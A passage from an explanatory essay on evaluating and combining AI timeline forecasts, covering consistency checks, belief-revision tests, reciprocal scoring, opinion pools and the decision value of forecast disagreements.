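The gain is also 0.013 if only the Automated Coder arrives on time, and if neither does. In a market with a subsidy of one dollar, that is a sure profit of 1.3 cents. For this rule there is a shortcut. If a is the product P(A) × P(B given A) and c is the stated probability of both, the profit is

−2 ln(√(ac) + √((1 − a)(1 − c))).

The profit is zero when a and c are equal. If the forecaster had said 10% instead of 20%, the contradiction would be twice as wide and the profit five times as large, at 6.7 cents. Paleka and colleagues counted a profit of one cent or more as a failure. A forecaster who gives an event 50% and its opposite 60% allows a profit of about one cent.

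### Are consistent forecasters more accurate?

To find out, Paleka and colleagues used 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 questions based on news articles. All were settled in mid-2024, after the language models' training data ended. An AI model combined the questions into logically related sets, and another step removed sets that didn't fit together properly. The forecasters were eight language models, with and without instructions to reason step by step. Most answered questions from 5,000 sets, taking each question separately. The researchers then compared how much each forecaster contradicted itself with its Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not).

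Forecasters that contradicted themselves less were generally more accurate. The correlation between average sure profit and Brier score was 0.62 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.49 on questions from the news. With a second measure of inconsistency, based on standard deviations, the correlations were 0.85 and 0.66. Of the individual rules, the conditional rule tracked accuracy most closely, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.71 for the sure profit. The correlations for the rule about an event and its opposite were erratic, at 0.60 and −0.36.

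Better AI models tend to be better at many things, which could explain much of this correlation. Errors on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the same Brier scores. Consistency, measured by sure profit, was only a slightly better guide to forecasting skill than MMLU.

Paleka and colleagues also wrote 900 questions that will be settled by 2028 and built 3,000 checks from them. People can use the checks to compare forecasters now, but nobody will know until 2028 whether scores on them still correlate with accuracy over several years.

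In one experiment, making a forecaster more consistent did not reliably make it more accurate. A program asked GPT-4o-mini several related questions, then replaced its answers with the probabilities to which a bettor would move them. The program contradicted itself less on the rules it was correcting for, but did not reliably improve on other rules. A forecaster can be consistent without being accurate. For example, someone who knows nothing about a subject can satisfy the rules about opposites and rewording by answering 50% to every question.

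Training for accuracy seems to improve consistency. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small AI model on about 52,000 questions generated from news reports, rewarding it for correct answers and well-judged confidence. It became more accurate, and much more consistent on long-term questions. Consistency may therefore be more a result of forecasting skill than a way to acquire it.

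A newer study, *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026), found an even closer link between the two. Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 AI models for the probabilities of various stock returns and calculated the largest profit per dollar staked that a bettor could guarantee by betting against each model's answers. This profit ranged from 0.2 cents for the most consistent model to 20 cents for the least. Its rank correlation with Brier scores was 0.91, although the scores differed little, from 0.197 to 0.216. The most consistent model's contradictions almost disappeared when it received all 14 questions about a stock at once. Irrelevant remarks in the question could make its contradictions about ten times as large.

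The method works no matter how far ahead the forecast is. For returns on a single day 2, 5 or 10 years ahead, the same model's sure profit was 0.7 to 0.8 cents, with no clear trend. But Andrews and Sarkar stress that a forecast can be consistent without being accurate. For example, somebody who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly consistent.

A forecaster trained on a fixed list of rules might learn only those rules. Paleka and colleagues suggested having an adversary look for rules that the forecaster is likely to break, and *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proposes such a training method.

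### Which checks apply to a timeline forecast?

A simulation model passes all of these checks automatically, because each run gives every milestone a date and the probabilities all come from the same runs. If 5,000 of 10,000 runs reach the Automated Coder by the end of 2028, and 3,000 of those reach the Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2029, then the probability of the first must be 50%, the probability of the second given the first must be 60%, and the probability of both must be 30%. Even a model that put every milestone in the year 3000 would pass, so consistency can't show whether the April or the December 2025 model is better.

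The checks are more useful for forecasts that people adjust by hand or give from intuition:

| Rule | What it requires of a timeline forecast |
|---|---|
| Later dates | The probability of arrival by 2035 is at least as high as the probability by 2030. |
| Entailment | The Superhuman AI Researcher, which can also do all the coding, is never more likely by a given date than the Automated Coder. |
| Rewording | Asking for the date at 50% and asking for the probability by that date give the same point on the curve. |
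| Conditional probability | The chance of two milestones together is the chance of one times the chance of the other given the first. |
| Weighted average | The overall probability is the average of the forecasts with and without a slowdown, weighted by the chance of each. |

In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the dates given for tasks and occupations broke the entailment rule, and the answers to the two forms of question broke the rewording rule. But different people answered the different versions, so the contradictions are between group results, and individual respondents may not have contradicted themselves.

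Lifland's January 2026 forecast is a good candidate for the entailment check. It includes a milestone beyond the Automated Coder: an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which AI Futures Project calls TED-AI or AGI. Lifland moved the model's median for the Automated Coder about a year and a half later, but moved its median for AGI a year and a half earlier because the model leaves out the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy. This put the medians three years closer together than in the model, though still in the right order. Such adjustments can make the two probability curves cross at early dates, giving the more demanding milestone the higher probability. Comparing the curves at a few dates would show whether they cross.

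### Predictable changes of mind

A forecaster who expects to raise a probability next month should raise it now. More precisely, today's probability of a fixed event should equal the average of the probabilities the forecaster might hold later, weighted by how likely the forecaster is to hold each one. Past revisions should therefore not help predict the next one.

Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, tested whether successive revisions were correlated in forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices. In 50 of 51 tests the correlation was positive, so an upward revision tended to follow another upward one. We would expect this pattern if forecasters absorbed news too slowly.

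People can change their minds too much as well as too little. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) gives a test for both faults that compares movement with uncertainty. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a probability p. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% and zero when the answer is known. On average, a rational forecaster's movement equals the fall in uncertainty, whatever the news is.

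Here is a timeline version of an example in the 2019 draft by Augenblick and Rabin. A milestone has a 50% chance of arriving in each of the three years before a deadline, if it hasn't arrived already. The chance of arrival by the deadline starts at 87.5%, so the initial uncertainty is 0.875 × 0.125 = 0.109.

| Arrival | Chance | Successive probabilities of meeting the deadline | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
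| First year | 50% | 87.5%, 100% | 0.016 |
| Second year | 25% | 87.5%, 75%, 100% | 0.078 |
| Third year | 12.5% | 87.5%, 75%, 50%, 100% | 0.328 |
| Not by the deadline | 12.5% | 87.5%, 75%, 50%, 0% | 0.328 |

The average of the movements, weighted by their chances, is 0.109, the same as the initial uncertainty. In the last row the probability falls every year, and each step is correct because a rational forecaster steadily lowers the probability of an event that keeps not happening. The lack of upward revisions therefore does not show that the forecaster is biased.

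The draft applied the test to more than 3,000 people who had forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events. Their movement was 20% greater than the fall in their uncertainty, so on average they changed their minds too much. Nordhaus's forecasters, by contrast, seem to have moved too slowly. Neither result is a reason to presume a particular fault in AI timelines.

Researchers have begun to use similar tests on AI systems. *Martingale Score* (2025) checks whether an AI's initial belief predicts which way it will change its mind. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) combines that score with Augenblick and Rabin's test and corrects both for errors in measuring beliefs, because random errors look like extra changes of mind.

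### Two forecasters' medians since 2018

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's records go back further than either of their group's models. The table shows their median dates for AGI. The April 2026 dates are approximate because AI Futures Project said in that month's update only that both medians had moved earlier by about a year and a half.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | – |
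| Early 2020 | 2050 | – |
| November 2020 | 2030 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | – | 2050 |
| December 2022 | 2027 | – |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | – | 2035 |
| December 2024 to January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July to August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2029 | Mid-2033 |

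The changes tend to come in runs. Kokotajlo's median moved earlier four times in a row, then later four times, then earlier once. Lifland's moved earlier five times, later twice, then earlier once. (This treats Lifland's 2035 and January 2035 as the same date.) In 11 of 15 cases, the next change was in the same direction as the last. If each direction were a coin toss, the probability of 11 or more would be about 6%.

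That looks like the pattern Nordhaus found, but the evidence is weak. The oldest dates are partly guesswork. In 2018 Kokotajlo gave a 30% chance of human-level AI by 2040, and in early 2020 he raised it to 40%. AI Futures Project inferred medians of 2070 and 2050 from those two probabilities, so a change of ten percentage points became one of twenty years. The 2030 date from November 2020 was for a "point of no return", which need not be the same event as AGI. The two forecasters also influence each other. An argument that Lifland and Jurkovic developed for their April 2025 model helped move Kokotajlo's median from 2027 to 2028, and early versions of the model moved Lifland's from 2035 to 2032.

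A more basic problem is that the rule about predictable revisions applies to probabilities, not medians. A median moves later as time passes without the event. In December 2022, Kokotajlo's median was about four and a half years away. Suppose the waiting time had the lognormal distribution used earlier, with a standard deviation of 0.7 on the log scale. Three years without AGI or other news would have moved the median from mid-2027 to October 2028. If the chance of arrival were instead the same every year, the median would have stayed four and a half years away and reached mid-2030. Kokotajlo's actual median in January 2026 was December 2030. Waiting alone could therefore account for little more than a third of the change or for nearly all of it, depending on the shape of the distribution, which can't be determined from the published medians.

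Augenblick and Rabin prove a similar point about expected values. Some rational forecaster could produce any given series of expected values, however much it swings, so the swings alone can't show that a person is irrational without knowing how uncertain the person was. In their example, an expectation that jumps back and forth between 0.01 and 0.99 is suspicious if the outcome must be 0 or 1, but unremarkable if it could be anything from −1,000 to 1,000.

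Probabilities for a fixed date avoid this problem. Lifland gave transformative AI by 2036 slightly more than a 10% chance in 2021 and about 20% in July 2022. In January 2026, Lifland's median for AGI was January 2035, so the probability of AGI by 2036 must have been slightly above 50%. If we treat these as forecasts of the same event, their total movement, measured as the sum of squared changes, is about 0.1² + 0.3² = 0.10. A rational forecaster who starts at 10% should average a total movement of 0.09 by the time the outcome is known, and the outcome of Lifland's forecast is still unknown.

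But 0.09 is only an average. For a single forecast that starts at 10%, Augenblick and Rabin's draft sets the threshold for rejecting the forecaster's rationality with 95% confidence at a total movement above 1.64. Even if AGI arrived tomorrow and took Lifland's probability from 50% to 100%, the total would be just 0.35. A rational forecaster who starts at 10% has up to a one-in-five chance of reaching 50%.

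More forecasts would make the test stronger. Nordhaus and Durlauf examined about 1,200 revisions in *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters*, while Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for AGI changed 17 times in total. The AI Futures Project tentatively plans quarterly updates. If each update gave probabilities for the same few dates, critics could eventually check the revisions properly. But the revisions would not be fully independent, because much of the same news would affect the probabilities of reaching a milestone by 2028, 2030 and 2035.

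The April 2026 update had the subtitle "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" Revising a forecast in both directions is a good sign but doesn't prove that the revisions are unpredictable.

### Paying forecasters to predict other forecasters

Reciprocal scoring replaces the missing outcome with other people's judgement. The organisers divide forecasters into separate groups and pay each person according to how close their forecast comes to the other group's median. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed the method for questions that nobody can settle for decades, or at all.

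If you expect another group to research a question carefully, the best way to predict its answer should be to research the question carefully yourself. This can fail if everyone expects everyone else to be lazy. Suppose three people win a prize only if they give the same estimate of pandemic deaths over the next century. They could all say zero without doing any work, and nobody would gain by changing their answer alone. But if they know that one of them always does serious research, the others have to do it too to match that person's answer.

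Karger and colleagues tested this on questions whose outcomes could be checked. In early June 2021, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including Covid cases, temperatures and oil prices. One group could win prizes for accuracy, another could win prizes for matching a panel of 17 superforecasters, and a control group could win prizes only by lottery. The table shows median errors, in standard deviations relative to the control group's average, so lower numbers mean more accurate forecasts.

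| Group | Error of the middle estimate | Error over five percentiles |
|---|---|---|
| Control | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Paid for accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Paid for matching the panel | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

For median estimates, reciprocal scoring worked as well as paying for accuracy. It did slightly worse on errors across the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.03). That is a drawback for timeline forecasts, where the spread of dates matters as much as the median.

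In the second study, run in the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of Covid and how 13 policies or combinations of policies would change that number. There were no known answers to score them against, so each person's bonus depended on the other team's median. The teams did not communicate, yet they ranked the policies very similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020. Both expected the greatest benefit from a package of mask rules, mask production and a three-week stay-at-home order. In a survey afterwards, 12 of 19 participants said they had always reported their true beliefs. The other seven said they had sometimes departed from them, by about 15% on average.

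One objection to this method is that if everyone in a field makes the same mistake, a forecaster who sees it will score better by repeating it. The Covid study shows that agreement can be weak evidence of accuracy. Its median forecast for deaths in 2020 was 280,000, but nearly 379,000 people died. For 2021 the median was about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 had died that year by the end of September. Other projections for 2020 were similar at the time, so reciprocal scoring may not have caused the error, but it did not prevent it.

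Karger and colleagues reply that organisers should recruit people with strong track records, because predicting a common bias won't improve a forecaster's score if the others are known to be well calibrated. Large teams also make it less tempting to leave out private information. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding the same fact, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. Later research on Covid policies offers some further support, since it also found that banning large gatherings was among the less effective measures, though it found weaker evidence for stay-at-home orders than the teams' ranking implied.

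This reply is less convincing for AI. The superforecasters had excellent general records, but in the tournament described earlier they underestimated AI progress by more than the experts did. An expert paid for matching them would have earned more by giving a less accurate forecast. The panel in the first study also had an advantage that no panel on AI timelines would have. Its members were competing for prizes based on real outcomes only weeks away, so anyone who predicted the panel's forecasts was indirectly predicting those outcomes.

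*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) still recommends reciprocal scoring for long-range questions. It argues that the method would be worth using even if it improved judgement only modestly and only one to five years ahead.

Reciprocal scoring also suits questions that no outcome can answer. The August 2026 forecasts are conditional on nobody slowing AI down. If a government does, we will never know when the Automated Coder would otherwise have arrived, so nobody can be rewarded under ordinary scoring for estimating that date well. Under reciprocal scoring, two panels could still forecast the date, then forecast it again assuming that a specified slowdown starts immediately.

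The word "immediately" matters because forecasters could otherwise treat the slowdown as a sign of fast AI progress. Karger and colleagues point out that a forecaster might expect more deaths if the government requires masks, simply because governments are more likely to require them in a bad epidemic. Similarly, a forecaster might give an earlier date for the Automated Coder if a slowdown happens, because governments are more likely to intervene when AI is advancing fast. Fixing the start of the slowdown at today's date removes that confusion, so the difference between the two forecasts estimates the delay the slowdown would cause.

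## How should the two be combined, and when does the gap change a decision?

Someone who has to act before the milestone arrives needs a single set of probabilities. They can use only one model, average the two models' dates, or average their probabilities. Averaging the probabilities is usually best when the models rest on different assumptions.

### Averaging probabilities or averaging dates

The weighted average of two forecasts is

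F(t) = w × F_A(t) + (1 − w) × F_B(t),

where w is the weight on forecast A, between 0 and 1. Statisticians call this a linear opinion pool. With simulation runs, it amounts to mixing the runs of both models in the proportions w and 1 − w.

Averaging Kokotajlo's and Lifland's August 2026 medians for the Automated Coder, November 2027 and January 2030, gives December 2028. Averaging their probabilities with equal weights gives a median of July 2028, five months earlier, because Kokotajlo's curve rises steeply in 2027 and 2028. By December 2028, Kokotajlo's probability is 77% and Lifland's is 36%, for an average of 57%. With three quarters of the weight on Kokotajlo, the combined median is February 2028, and with three quarters on Lifland it is March 2029.

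The two kinds of average can also give the same result. For the April and December 2025 models, both averages give a median of about mid-2030 once the April forecast excludes dates that had already passed.

A Vincent average combines the two forecasts by averaging their dates at each percentile. For example, its 10% date is the average of the dates at which the two forecasts reach 10%.

| Forecast | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
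|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |
| Average of probabilities | February 2027 | July 2028 | About 2045 |
| Average of dates | About April 2027 | December 2028 | About 2050 |

A simpler example shows what is wrong with averaging dates. Suppose one forecast is a bell curve centred on the start of 2030 and the other a bell curve centred on the start of 2040, each with a standard deviation of two years. Averaging the dates gives a bell curve centred on 2035, again with a standard deviation of two years. It puts 38% of its probability within a year of that date, although each forecaster gave those two years only 2%. The pool keeps the 2%. Its variance follows from a formula in *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health*:

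σ² = Σ wᵢσᵢ² + Σ wᵢ(μᵢ − μ)²,

where μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of each forecast and μ is the mean of the pool. Here that is 4 + 25 = 29, so the pool's standard deviation is 5.4 years. The second term is the disagreement between the forecasters, which averaging the dates cancels out.

Averaging the dates never gives a larger variance than pooling, but it can give a longer 80% interval, as it does for Kokotajlo and Lifland. The interval is long because the average includes half of Lifland's wait until 2070. The pool's extra variance comes from even later dates.

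Epidemiologists have the same problem when they project an epidemic under a policy that no government adopts, because no outcome can show which way of combining the models was better. *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* recommends choosing a method based on why the forecasts disagree. If they differ only by something like sampling error, as two batches of runs from one timeline model would, averaging the dates is reasonable. If they differ because nobody knows which assumptions are right, the disagreement is part of the uncertainty and the pool should keep it. The April and December models differ mostly for the second reason. The pool can also include a chance that the event never happens, which an average of dates cannot.

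When there are several models, one compromise is to drop the highest and lowest probabilities at each date and average the rest. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* compared this trimmed pool with the ordinary one and with a version of the date average. For the three August forecasts, trimming would leave only Halstead's curve at nearly every date, giving one person a lot of influence just for being in the middle.

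An equal-weight pool gives any outcome at least half the probability that the better model gave it, so its logarithmic score can be at most ln 2, or about 0.69, worse than the better model's. Someone who picks the wrong model has no such limit on how much worse their score can be. However, the pool never beats the better model on a single outcome.

The weights should also change as evidence comes in. If no Automated Coder has arrived by the end of 2028, the likelihood ratio of 2.8 calculated earlier would raise Lifland's weight from 50% to 74%.

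### Where the weights come from

Without a track record, the weight given to a model can only reflect someone's judgement of how likely its assumptions are to be right. For its 2023 review of older forecasts, Epoch AI asked eight staff members to judge five models this way. On average, they gave 0.50 to Bio Anchors, 0.28 to Tom Davidson's "semi-informative priors" (which treats AI research as a long series of attempts that have failed so far), 0.16 to a model based on past jumps in economic growth, and 0.03 to each of the other two.

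The individual weights behind the average varied widely. One person gave Bio Anchors a weight of 0.14 and another gave it 0.83. The first person's weights, applied to the models' published probabilities, imply about a 16% chance of transformative AI by 2050, and the second's imply about 41%. Epoch AI's combined figure was 27%, with a median of 2089.

Epoch AI took a weighted average of the models' probabilities because each model starts from different assumptions, and each weight represents the chance that a model's assumptions hold. For five forecasts made by human judgement, it used the geometric mean of the odds, because those forecasters had already weighed the models and evidence they knew about. This method gives more influence to confident forecasts. If one person gives an event a 1% chance (odds of 1 to 99) and another gives it 50% (1 to 1), the geometric mean of the odds is about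 1 to 10, or 9%, while the plain average of the probabilities is over 25%.

The judgement forecasts had a combined median of 2045, mainly because each was much earlier than most of the models' forecasts. Epoch AI warned that combined dates depend on the weights and even more on the method of combination. That is true of forecasts as far apart as those of its five models, but the method matters less when forecasts are close. For example, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's adjusted forecasts for the end of 2028 combine to 57% with a plain average and 59% with the geometric mean of the odds.

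In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues each made a forecast by taking a weighted average of three methods, based on time horizon, coding uplift and revenue. All three forecasters gave coding uplift the most weight. They found it easier to estimate how much an Automated Coder would speed up programmers than to estimate its time horizon or the revenue it would bring in. They also expected coding uplift to grow more steadily than time horizon. However, time horizon is easier to measure than coding uplift. Revenue is also easy to measure, but it depends on much besides coding ability, such as how much computing power a company sets aside for customers.

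These reasons all concern the methods, not the dates they produce. Someone who gives a model less weight because its date looks too late counts their own opinion twice, once in the weight and once in whatever they use instead.

### Allowing for a model that is wrong altogether

Both models in a pool can be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the event and A means that the argument is sound, then

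P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

Their example is a safety report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report contains a serious flaw and, if it does, a one-in-a-thousand chance of the catastrophe. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure.

The allowance matters much less for moderate probabilities. Suppose a timeline model has a one-in-five chance of being badly wrong. If it gives an event 50% and the fallback forecast gives 30%, the combined figure is 46%. If the model gives 4% and the fallback gives 20%, the combined figure is 7.2%, nearly double the model's. The allowance therefore has the largest proportional effect in the tails of a forecast, where the model's simulation runs are also least informative.

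A one-in-five chance that a timeline model's argument is unsound may be reasonable. Ord and colleagues used retraction rates to argue that at least one scientific paper in a thousand has a serious flaw, but timeline models are less mature than most published science, and programming errors affected both April 2025 models. Ord and colleagues divide soundness into three parts: the background theory is adequate, the model built on it is adequate, and the calculations are correct. If the chances of these were, for illustration, 95%, 90% and 95%, the whole argument would be sound only 81% of the time. The April models neglected diminishing returns, a flaw in the model rather than the calculations, so checking the code would not have revealed it.

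An allowance for error pulls very low probabilities up and very high ones down, so it can make a forecast earlier or later, depending on the fallback. Lifland moved the December model's median from late 2030 to mid-2032, so his fallback was evidently later than the model's forecast. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, he made a smaller allowance for unknown mistakes than in April because the new model was better tested.

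The formula shows how large Lifland's allowance was. A curve through the model's published median and 90th percentile gives about 57% by mid-2032. A one-in-five chance that the model is wrong, with a fallback of 20% by that date, brings this down to

0.8 × 57% + 0.2 × 20% = 50%.

The same one-in-five allowance reproduces Halstead's August cuts of about ten percentage points for January 2030 and January 2035 if the fallback gives 20% by the first date and 40% by the second. Other combinations fit equally well, such as a 50% allowance with an earlier fallback. If forecasters stated the allowance and the fallback separately, it would be easier to see whether they distrust the model or simply expect a later date.

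For two models, the full formula is

F = (1 − q) × [w × F_A + (1 − w) × F_B] + q × F_C,

where q is the chance that both models are badly wrong and F_C is a forecast that doesn't depend on either. A survey of experts or a very wide distribution could serve as F_C. Another version of the same model could not.

### When agreement counts for less

The value of q depends on how much the models have in common. Suppose each has a 20% chance of a serious flaw. If the flaws are unrelated, both models are flawed 4% of the time, and adding a third such model brings the chance that all are flawed below 1%. If instead half of each model's 20% comes from a shared assumption, two models are both flawed 11% of the time and three are all flawed 10% of the time. Adding more models that share the assumption can't bring the figure below 10%.

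The AI Futures Project called it "a somewhat encouraging sign" that its three August methods agreed. Kokotajlo had guessed the inputs before anyone calculated the results, and he was struck that the methods had agreed "independently".

They were independent in that limited sense, but they shared a good deal else:

- All three rely on the same model of AI progress. The revenue method, for example, assumes that revenue rises tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and takes the speed of the index's rise from that model.
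- One person chose the inputs for all three methods. Lifland had also seen the results of a simplified uplift model before choosing the inputs for that method.
- The forecasters relied on one another. Kokotajlo's doubling time for coding uplift was longer than the survey data suggested, partly out of deference to Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt.

Kokotajlo also saw "interesting convergence" with the date from grading *AI 2027*. But the same group wrote the scenario, and the pace estimate reuses some of the same data, including revenue and the speed-up of research.

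A standard formula shows roughly how much such agreement is worth. If n estimates have equally large errors, with a correlation of ρ between each pair, they are worth n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent estimates. Three estimates with a correlation of 0.7 are therefore worth 1.25 independent ones, which justifies making a forecast's spread about 11% narrower, compared with about 42% if all three were independent. Kokotajlo's slight narrowing was about right for methods this closely related, even if one disputes the word "independently".

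Events over the next three months showed how estimates like these can all be wrong for the same reason. The August model assumed the capabilities index was rising at 15 points a year. If the doubled pace METR found at Anthropic is typical of the leading companies, that figure was too low for all three methods. Lifland and colleagues made a large revision in November, even though the three methods had agreed in August.

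Later evidence can also fail to test a shared assumption. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that METR's findings concern only the automation of AI research. The AI Futures Project treats the step from there to AI that matches top experts at almost everything as one more research milestone. People with longer timelines often think this step requires data from other fields, which faster AI research wouldn't supply. Agreement among the group's methods on a date for that milestone can't settle this objection, because they all treat the step as a research milestone. Tadepalli also thinks growth in computing power for experiments probably explains part of the acceleration at Anthropic.

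### An 18-month project

In a discussion of the gap between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians, under the August post by Lifland and colleagues, one commenter argued that neither the ratio of the waiting times nor the difference in years measures what matters for action, and asked for a measure somewhere in between. Medians of one day and ten days away would call for much the same response, despite the tenfold ratio, and a one-year difference matters more when the milestone is near than when it is a decade away.

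For a particular decision, a better measure is the probability each forecast gives to the Automated Coder arriving before the date that matters. Suppose a project, such as a training course for junior programmers or a tool that helps people write code, starts in mid-August 2026, lasts 18 months and is worthless if the Automated Coder arrives before it is finished. The only date that matters is then mid-February 2028. If p is the chance that the project finishes before the Automated Coder arrives, the project is worth starting when it costs less than p times its benefit.

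The table uses the same curves as before and an invented project that costs $1 million and brings $2 million if it finishes in time. (The dollar amounts are more precise than the forecasts deserve, so that the sums can be followed.)

| Forecast | Chance of finishing first | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 41% | −$172,000 |
| Halstead | 64% | +$272,000 |
| Lifland | 77% | +$545,000 |
| Equal-weight pool of Kokotajlo and Lifland | 59% | +$187,000 |

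The project is worth doing if its cost is below 41% of its benefit under Kokotajlo's forecast, or below 77% under Lifland's. The choice of forecast changes the decision only when the cost falls between those two thresholds. The width of that range, 36 percentage points, is the vertical gap between the two curves on the day the project ends. The gap reaches its maximum of 41 points for a project ending around January 2029. For a project lasting only three months, it would be about two points, and hardly anyone would need to choose between the forecasts.

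All three forecasts assume that nobody slows AI down, but the project's owner has to account for the possibility that someone will. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a slowdown that would delay the milestone past February 2028. Kokotajlo's 41% chance of the milestone arriving after that date then rises to 0.7 × 41% + 0.3 × 100% = 59%, and the project is worth starting after all. Ignoring a possible slowdown could therefore be as harmful as choosing the wrong forecaster.

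Some choices depend only on the early end of a forecast. Suppose a company wants a new security plan in place before the chance that the Automated Coder has arrived exceeds 10%. Its deadline is January 2027 according to Kokotajlo and Halstead, and June 2027 according to Lifland. If the company starts in August 2026 and the plan takes four months, it meets both deadlines, and the 26 months between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians make no difference. If the plan takes eight months, the company meets only the June deadline, and would have to speed up or cut the plan down to meet the January one.

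A different plan may also remove the need to choose between the forecasts. Mowshowitz argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 might allow, or if it fails without a fallback when the crucial events come later. Suppose the project's owner could produce a simpler version in nine months for $500,000, with a benefit of $1.2 million if it is finished in time. The chance of that is 72% under Kokotajlo's forecast and 92% under Lifland's, which gives expected gains of about $369,000 and $599,000. The short version now has a higher expected gain than the long one under both forecasts, so the disagreement no longer affects the decision.

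### When is it worth studying the gap?

Research into which forecast is better has practical value only if it could change a decision. If the owner of the $1 million project trusts Kokotajlo and Lifland equally, they would go ahead without further research, for an expected gain of $187,000. A perfect study would have a 50% chance of favouring Kokotajlo, in which case the owner would cancel and avoid an expected loss of $172,000. The study is therefore worth at most half of that, $86,000.

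An imperfect study is worth far less. If it identifies the better forecast 80% of the time, a result in Kokotajlo's favour barely justifies cancelling, and the study's value falls to about $14,000. If it is right 70% of the time, the owner should go ahead whatever the result, so the study is worth nothing. It has value only if it is right more than about 76% of the time.

Research is worth most when the project's expected gain under the pooled forecast is near zero. If the project cost $1.19 million, that gain would be close to zero and a perfect study would be worth about $180,000. If it cost $600,000, the project would be worth funding under either forecast, so the same study would be worth nothing to the owner, despite the five-year gap between the two models. A government or a large company makes many decisions that depend on the same dates, so it can add up the study's value across all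 of them and justify much more research than one project could.

Research can also delay the project. If the owner waits three months for the perfect study, the project finishes in May 2028, and its chance of finishing before the milestone under Lifland's forecast drops from 77% to 73%. The delay alone cuts the study's value roughly in half. It can be better to start at once and review the decision after three months. With steady spending, $833,000 of the cost would remain by then, so finishing the project would be worthwhile if its chance of beating the milestone were still above 42%.

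In November 2026 such a review would have been a close call. By then all three forecasters gave the Automated Coder more than a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, so under each forecast the project had less than a 50% chance of finishing first. A study designed to choose between the August forecasts would have missed the possibility that both put the arrival too late. The most useful research would have directly measured how fast AI was improving, because the result could have shifted weight onto F_C as well as between the two models.
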